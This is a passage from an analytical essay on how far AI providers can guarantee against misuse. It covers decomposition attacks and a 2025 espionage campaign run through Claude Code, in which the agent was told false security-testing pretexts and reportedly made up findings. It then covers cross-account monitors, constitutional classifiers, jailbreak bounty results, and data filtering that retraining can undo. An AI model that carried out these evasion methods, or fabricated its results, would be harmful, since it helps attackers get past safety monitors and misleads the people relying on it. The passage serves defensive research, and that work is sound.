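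A provider can enforce the limit by withholding some answers at random. It gives the real answer with probability *t* and a blank otherwise, where *t* is the smaller of 1 and ε divided by the leakage of the most revealing possible answer. Honest users whose questions fall under this rule get a fraction *t* of the model's usefulness.

Suppose a provider wants to limit an attacker's total gain to 0.5 bits, the most revealing answer leaks 0.25 bits, and the dependence term is zero.

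| Questions the attacker can ask | Leakage allowed per answer (ε) | Share of answers the provider can give (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 bits | 100% |
| 20 | 0.025 bits | 10% |
| 200 | 0.0025 bits | 1% |

Allowing ten times as many questions means giving a tenth as many answers, to honest users as well as to the attacker. The guarantee therefore requires a firm limit on how many questions one attacker can ask. A provider can't enforce that limit if it can't tell which questions come from the same person.

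Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real model. How much the most revealing answer leaks depends on what every possible attacker already believes, and the provider would also need a full list of forbidden questions. The theorem is more useful for showing how the loss to honest users grows. That loss is mainly on subjects close to the forbidden one, since a more general bound in the same paper allows a model to stay useful where honest questions have little to do with the forbidden ones.

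Glukhov and colleagues also used their measure in an experiment with questions on hazardous biology and chemistry. With a small Mistral model as the attacker, decomposition leaked about twice as much information on biology as a standard jailbreak (0.95 against 0.43) and set off the filters less than a third as often. In chemistry, the difference was small enough to be chance with the Mistral attacker, but it was clear with a Llama attacker.

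### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have also presented parts of a real operation as routine work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few. The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks that each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

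Besides splitting the attack into smaller tasks, the attackers told Claude that they worked for genuine security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Some of the tasks, such as trying out stolen passwords, would look legitimate only to someone who believed that story. The case is therefore at least as much evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about missing context as for the risk from decomposition.

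The scale of the activity eventually exposed the attackers. At its peak, they sent several requests a second, which no human could do. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts. The pattern across many requests revealed an attack that single requests had not, but only after the group had already broken into some organisations.

Critics objected that outsiders couldn't check the account. Security firms usually publish technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, so that others can search their own systems for them, but Anthropic published none. The company also acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The 80 to 90% figure therefore measures the AI's share of the work without accounting for how useful that work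 was.

### Monitoring a whole sequence

The natural defense against decomposition is to judge a user's requests together. Researchers often score monitors that do this by AUC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

Brown and colleagues (2025) found that a standard classifier that read one prompt at a time scored only 0.60 on decomposed requests, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. They then built a monitor that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and passed them to a larger model to judge together. This raised the larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, although a smaller model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Attackers could weaken the monitor by mixing in many harmless requests, because catching these attackers then meant raising more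 false alarms.

A monitor for agents also has to act at the right time, because nobody can recall stolen data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent that commits at message 25 of a long session to sending a phishing email, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 might interrupt innocent work, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late. The paper counts an alarm as well timed only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack.

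Most of the monitors tested caught 78 to 96% of the decomposition attacks when allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless sessions. The best monitor's first alarm was well timed in only about half of the attacks. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In practice, a 10% false alarm rate would also be very high, since it means interrupting one honest session in ten.

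Monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions also flagged sessions in which no harm occurred. In most cases, they flagged 28 to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused at its first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms, though a provider deciding whether to close the user's account might consider them valid. In their artificial data, one AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and other models marked where the harm began.

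### Monitoring many accounts

An attacker who opens several accounts can defeat a monitor that follows one user at a time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A weaker model split hacking exercises among stronger agents, each of which knew only its own part. The weaker model solved 37 to 40% of the exercises this way, compared with none in an ordinary agent set-up. A standard monitor almost always caught exercises split up within one conversation, but it caught the distributed version only about 20% of the time.

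They propose a monitor that works across accounts. It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic. The table compares it with a standard monitor on simulated traffic.

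| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor was better at both levels of traffic and caught attacks about 30% earlier. But both monitors did worse when there was more harmless traffic, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues say their monitor does not solve the problem. During two months of red-team attacks, though, it unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks as well, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

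A related problem is model copying, in which people collect a model's answers through many accounts and train another model on them. Each question is harmless, but the collection breaks the provider's rules. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) inserted simulated campaigns of this kind into real chat records. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught essentially none of them. A monitor that looked for coordinated groups caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

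Honest users also act together, for example when a whole class has the same homework due, so a campaign is visible only if it stands out more than the most coordinated honest group that week. When attackers held 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. On a large service, even a big campaign could easily fall below that share.

### When nobody has the whole sequence

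Grouping similar requests still doesn't reveal who will combine the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that this can be impossible to discover. For example, three accounts that each ask for a piece of code may belong to three honest programmers, or to one attacker who will join the pieces on a private computer. The provider receives exactly the same requests in both cases, so no analysis, however intelligent, can tell them apart.

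The proof also shows how many honest requests a provider must block to stop such an attack. Let *d* be the number of honest requests for whichever piece of the attack the fewest honest users request. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from these, and the provider is willing to block *B* honest requests on average, a single attempt succeeds with probability at least 1 − *B*/*d*. For example, if there are 20 honest requests and the provider is willing to block two, the attacker succeeds at least 90% of the time, and the provider would have to block all 20 to be certain of stopping the attack.

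The provider can do much better if honest users have long-standing accounts and attackers have to open new ones. In the data that Sun and colleagues assembled, stopping every attack in that case meant blocking about 0.8% of the honest requests for the same pieces, compared with 17.5% when every account was new. But this advantage disappeared when attackers could retry. When the provider kept false alarms low, attackers who could try each piece twice succeeded 37% of the time, and those who could try 16 times succeeded 92%.

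Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences, allowing each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of other traffic. When the tasks were of new kinds and many honest users wanted the same pieces, attacks got past every defence that kept to these limits at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always on the second. When honest requests for the pieces were rare, attacks got past the best defence about 40% of the time on the first attempt and 84% of the time over five attempts. Monitoring is therefore more promising for pieces that hardly anyone needs for honest work. But these were artificial programming tasks, and there is no public data on how often honest users ask for the same things as attackers.

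Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need something beyond the requests, such as reliable evidence of who owns each account or a real cost for opening a new one. Such measures work within one company, but if an attacker uses two companies' models, neither company has the whole sequence of requests unless they share data. Anthropic noted that in the espionage case it had information only about the use of Claude.

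A model on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any provider. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, Anthropic would have received only requests for sound, secure programs, because the weak model added the flaws elsewhere. Even a perfect monitor that knew who the customer was would have found nothing harmful in the sequence of requests. Anthropic could have stopped the attack only by refusing ordinary programming help, which would have placed the burden on honest users that Narayanan and Kapoor described.

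How much an attacker gains this way depends on the local model. Llama 2 13B was too weak to make much use of Claude's programs. An attacker whose local model could do the whole task would not need a second model.

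## How close do refusal training and classifiers come to a guarantee?

Splitting a task into harmless parts takes skill, and some dangerous requests are hard to disguise. Providers try to stop such requests with refusal training and classifiers, which have both improved a great deal since 2024. Testers have attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours, and the results give some idea of how often they fail and how much a record of few failures proves.

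### Refusal training

Refusal training starts with a model that will answer almost anything. The developer collects harmful requests, then either trains the model on examples of good refusals or has it write several answers to each request and rewards the ones that human raters or another model judge best. Each round adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to refuse requests like those in training. The model develops a strong tendency to refuse, but no rule forces it to. Attackers have kept finding ways to phrase, disguise or build up to a request so that the model doesn't refuse it.

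In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 5,681 attempts to extract information about chemical weapons. They included only attempts that had worked on a model without safety training. Claude's safety training stopped 14% of them.

More recent training works much better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of such a gap can come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that other AI models wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training.

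Even at a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses attackers that adapt during a conversation, and for a budget of *n* attempts it counts the model as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in all *n*.

OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests without its classifiers, so the system card is one of the few company reports of how well a model resists attack by itself. Most other published figures are for a model and its classifiers together.

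### From a written list to a classifier

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers from a plain-English list of what is and isn't allowed, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the model may explain high-school chemistry or list common medicines, but it may not help anyone obtain restricted chemicals or produce them in quantity.

A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category on the list. The developers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and they have a model invent new attacks. They then train two classifiers on the results, along with a large pool of harmless requests to reduce false alarms. The input classifier checks the prompt, while the output classifier scores the answer again after each token and cuts it off if the score gets too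 high. If a new danger appears, the developers can amend the list and generate new examples.

The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that defeat the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many different questions and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. An attack that works only occasionally would therefore be of little use. OpenAI takes a similar view of biology and worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of its safeguards.

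Partial protection might be enough to stop misuse that takes many steps. The most successful tester of Anthropic's prototype got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer a model of this kind only as an illustration, because real steps aren't independent or equally hard. An attacker could also find some of the missing answers elsewhere.

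To test the prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 3,242. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical as a product.

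Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons, most of which Claude's training alone had let through. But human testers had not attacked this version, only the earlier one, which held up well but was too strict to release.

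### Judging questions and answers together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the first generation of constitutional classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through something harmless, such as a long computer program, and tells the model to put them back together. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemicals as food flavourings. The output classifier received only the answer, so it could not identify the chemicals. Glukhov and colleagues had proved in 2023 that filters of this kind are vulnerable to codes they cannot decode.

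Attacks that make a model disguise its answers also make those answers less accurate, because the model has to solve the problem and disguise the answer at the same time. On a test of graduate-level science, one such attack reduced Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32%. Cunningham and colleagues found this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

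Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Paid testers attacked both designs with eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious failure if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000 but cost 50% more to run.

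To reduce computation, a smaller classifier runs before the larger one. It checks all traffic and passes about 10% to the larger classifier, which determines whether to block it. The smaller classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, which reads the internal activity of the model it protects. At each token *t*, the probe calculates

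*p*ₜ = σ(**w** · **a**ₜ + *b*),

where **a**ₜ is the list of numbers that the network's layers have computed at that point, **w** and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm. The model has to compute **a**ₜ anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%, before applying σ. The combination works better than either part alone because probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

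| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million queries | Running cost (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

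The fall in cost is certain, but the improvement in security is less so because there were so few failures. If the exchange classifier were no stronger than the old design, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four. For the final system, the figure is about one in seven. The test campaigns also differed in their questions, rewards and protected models.

The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic in a trial from December 2025 to January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so most of the reduction came before the new design.

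A low average can also hide heavy blocking in one field, as it did when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

### What a clean record proves

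Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The earlier rule, that *n* failures in a row imply a success rate of at most about 3/*n*, also applies to hours of testing. If people like these testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, then with 95% confidence that rate is at most 3/1,700 per hour, or about one per 570 hours.

That is a weak limit for a product with very many users. Seventy people would put in 560 hours in one eight-hour day. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 1,700 hours of testing can't establish that. To lower the limit to one per 100,000 hours, testers would have to work for 300,000 hours without success, which is about 150 years of full-time work for one person. The testers also found one serious failure that fell short of a universal jailbreak. For failures of that kind, the same method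 gives an upper limit of about one per 370 hours.

Even this limit holds only if future attackers resemble the testers, and they may not. The testers worked for a reward of at most $35,000, while a government or a criminal gang could spend much more. How the hours are divided also matters. The only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took its discoverer 100 hours, and ten people who each give up after ten hours may never find one. Attackers also share what works, so many people can use one successful jailbreak.

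Some differences between the 2025 test and real misuse favour the provider. Anthropic told participants how the system worked and which of their answers had met the standard for a reward, which is help a novice criminal would not get.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that paid testers made 569,000 queries to the two-stage system without the probe and found no single jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in detail. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The testers' results were therefore a poor guide to what more determined attackers could do. The final system has a better record than the two-stage one, but that record comes from the same kind of test.

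### Tests by outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the leading developers, describes two years of its tests in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, and the answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The jailbreaks did become much harder to find. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older model with a publicly known method, and more than 7 hours to devise a new method for the newer one. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. But this progress was limited to certain companies and subjects, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

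More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In one public competition, differences in the models' scientific ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't.

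The UK AI Security Institute continued to find weaknesses in 2026. In February, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, it announced boundary point jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says produces universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". Automated attacks are a particular problem for a bound measured in hours of human work.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures resistance to jailbreaks in money instead of time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak attempt, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

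The cost of defeating a safeguard is a useful measure because it accounts for attackers' repeated attempts. A $14,000 cost would deter most people with a passing interest in causing harm, but it would be a minor expense for a foreign intelligence service. An attacker who can choose among products only has to pay to defeat the least protected one that is capable enough for the task.

The UK institute still thinks strong safeguards are worthwhile because they give society time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so even if the first models with a dangerous ability are well defended, models with weaker protection, or none, will eventually have it too. This is a good argument for imperfect safeguards, but it implies that they cannot provide a lasting guarantee.

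### Why hacking is harder

Anthropic's best results come from tests about weapons of mass destruction, a field narrow enough for a classifier to block with a wide safety margin. The UK institute often found models much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological weapons. The institute suggests that misuse may be easier to prevent without interfering with useful work when few harmless requests resemble it.

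In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers both search for flaws and write code to exploit them. Developers who train a classifier from a written list of rules need examples of allowed and disallowed exchanges, but in this field the same exchange could belong in either group.

The reasons for focusing on universal jailbreaks are also weaker in this field. A hacker can run attack code and find out immediately whether it works, so unreliable help is still useful, and one good answer may sometimes be enough.

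OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026 with what the company called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified for the test, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

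Claude Fable 5 had a similar problem in June. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted the model shortly after its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions, and the model returned the next day with the problem addressed. FAR.AI's test, published four weeks later, suggests that the repaired safeguards were fairly strong. But the model had already been on sale for several days with a weakness that Anthropic's testing had not prevented.

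For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relies partly on information about the user. If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of hacking requests and the company monitors more of the user's activity. At launch, OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work. It also warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including some not obviously related to security. The company considers these measures sufficient for release, but much of the protection comes from decisions about accounts, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

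### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

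The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted this time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

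People who think developers can control misuse may find the release pause reassuring. It fits Amodei's view that the danger depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Anthropic found that its classifiers didn't meet its standard and held back products it could have sold. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Neither company treats the problem as hopeless, and the fall in refusals and running costs between 2025 and 2026 shows how quickly classifiers can improve.

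Sceptics can point out that Anthropic had published its strongest results only ten months earlier, for classifiers protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 against questions about weapons. Those results didn't establish that the same methods would be good enough for a more capable model, which could do more damage each time the safeguards failed. A test record is therefore evidence about one model and one set of safeguards, and the developer has to repeat the tests for each new release. In the passage about the pause, Amodei gives neither the standard nor the size of the shortfall, so readers can't judge from it how close the classifiers were.

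Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. If that training were enough, a weak classifier would be no reason to delay a release. By pausing to wait for better classifiers, the company acted on the view that the weights alone are not safe enough to offer to the public.

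## Can a dangerous capability be left out of the model?

Refusal training and classifiers try to block the use of knowledge a model already contains. A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. This is the most promising basis for a guarantee about the model itself, because it doesn't depend on identifying who is asking, and a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model lacks. The approach is useful only for abilities that most people can do without.

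Leaving a dangerous capability out matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove refusals and filters more easily than they can teach a model what it lacks. Users can still teach it by retraining, so researchers measure tamper resistance, the amount of retraining needed to undo a safeguard.

### Unlearning

The cheaper way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a finished model is to train it on everything and remove that knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. One widely tested method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), retrains the model so that dangerous text produces something like random internal activity, while harmless text produces the same activity as before. Another method, circuit breaking, shifts the activity produced by dangerous text in directions unrelated to the original ones.

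After unlearning, models do badly on questions about the forbidden subject, but the effect doesn't last. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and found that several hundred steps of retraining, or fewer, consistently undid the existing techniques. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of text. Retraining probably works so quickly because unlearning mostly hides knowledge that is still in the weights.

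Even retraining on harmless text can remove the protection. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and retrained them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the protection quickly failed. A company that retrained such a model on its own documents could remove the protection without noticing.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, instead removed the dangerous text before training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and instructional material. Their filter worked in three steps:

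1. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. It approved about nine documents in ten without further checks and flagged the rest.
3. A classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and decided which to remove.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. A milder version used the classifier in the second phase and discarded 5.0% of that phase's documents.

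The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model all the options together, and on it the filtered models scored no better than chance. The filtered models matched a model trained on the unfiltered data in general knowledge and reasoning.

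The team then attacked the models by retraining them on text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. Retraining on Wikipedia articles did not restore any of the dangerous capability.

This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing time. They assume the attacker has a suitable collection of text, which may be hard to assemble, and knows how to retrain a model. But only one attacker needs to do this, because anyone can then download the retrained copy.

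The test also measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon, and even the unfiltered model answered only about half of the original questions correctly. The experiment therefore can't show how well filtering would work on a leading model, which has far more knowledge and can reason about facts it wasn't trained on.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into the training data. This added no convincing protection, and the models often scored higher on the test afterwards. The team suspects that biology-sounding text helped the models guess.

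### Supplying the missing text

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker who has the right papers can therefore paste them into the prompt, or connect the model to a search tool, without retraining it.

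Circuit breaking partly made up for this weakness, because it stopped models from using dangerous text even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering worked best across the attacks. But when the team both retrained the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence they tested failed.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model probably adds little if the attacker can find the information with a search engine. This is convincing for a small model that repeats a sentence from an abstract, but less so for a leading model, which can read hundreds of papers, combine their methods and explain to a novice what went wrong in an experiment. Such a model could help an attacker a great deal without having memorised any of the papers.

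### Finer filters

When a mostly harmless document contains a few dangerous sentences, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the harmless text with them. A model can learn from the sentences that are kept, as GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

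In experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than an ordinary model on biology, but just as well in other subjects.

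After refusal training, the model trained with a blank marker in place of each medical token refused medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. A model may need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it, but Rathi and Radford suggest that this one only had to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. Filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, however, so a developer couldn't easily train such a model to refuse questions about one branch but answer questions about another.

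Their retraining results are less encouraging for document filtering, the simpler method. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a gap of more than tenfold between document filtering and unlearning. The two studies used different subjects, models and measures, so the size of document filtering's advantage over unlearning evidently depends on the test.

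Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained the model to be bad at the forbidden subject. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss ℓ, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. In simplified form, each step is

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(kept text),

where η sets the size of the step and ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. After every 50 of these steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one in the opposite direction:

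θ ← θ + *c*η∇ℓ(removed text),

where *c* was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. They again used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker then needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression during training |
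|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, and this effect grew with each increase in model size. Unlearning after filtering added little at any size. But the absolute numbers are small. Two million tokens is about as much text as 15 novels, and roughly 0.01% of the largest model's training data.

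These figures probably make the attacker's job look somewhat easier than it is, because predicting medical text is easier than answering medical questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of the original training, the suppressed models still answered medical questions worse than models with document filtering alone, but no longer worse than models with token filtering.

Another approach keeps the dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. The method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) produces a core model and an additional module in one training run. According to Maiwald and colleagues, techniques of this kind let the developer remove the parameters that hold the dangerous knowledge before release and offer the complete model only to trusted users. The developer of a closed model would then not have to choose one level of knowledge for everyone.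 If the model is open-weight, the developer would have to withhold the module, and an attacker could still try to retrain the published core.

### Filtering in biological models

Developers already filter the training data of some specialised biological models. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Researchers use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and those predictions could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Most developers publish their models' weights. Two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were trained on data that excluded many viruses or viral proteins.

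Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this safeguard on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some models on all the available proteins and others on all but the viral ones, then compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect proteins with laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation between predictions and results was 0.196 higher in the largest unfiltered model than in the smallest, but only 0.071 higher in the largest filtered model than in the smallest. Filtering hardly changed performance on other proteins.

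The protection was uneven. Most of the drop in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the filtered model predicted mutations in the influenza family almost as well as the unfiltered one. One probable reason is that filtering reduced performance most where the unfiltered models had been best.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model and about $15 for a model a fifth of the size. If the cost keeps rising with size, it might eventually deter some attackers. But the filtered model also improved on viral proteins when the team retrained it only on laboratory results for non-viral ones. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. Ordinary scientific use could therefore weaken the safeguard without anyone supplying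 the missing data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the large Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried leaving a capability out of a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model on its own servers on 23 October and published the weights by 4 November. According to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

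While developing the model, Moonshot noticed that its ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with more training. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks on which the model practised and received rewards. Moonshot had apparently not set out to build a hacking model. For the public release, it removed the security material from both sources and kept the general programming tasks.

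It measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
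|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
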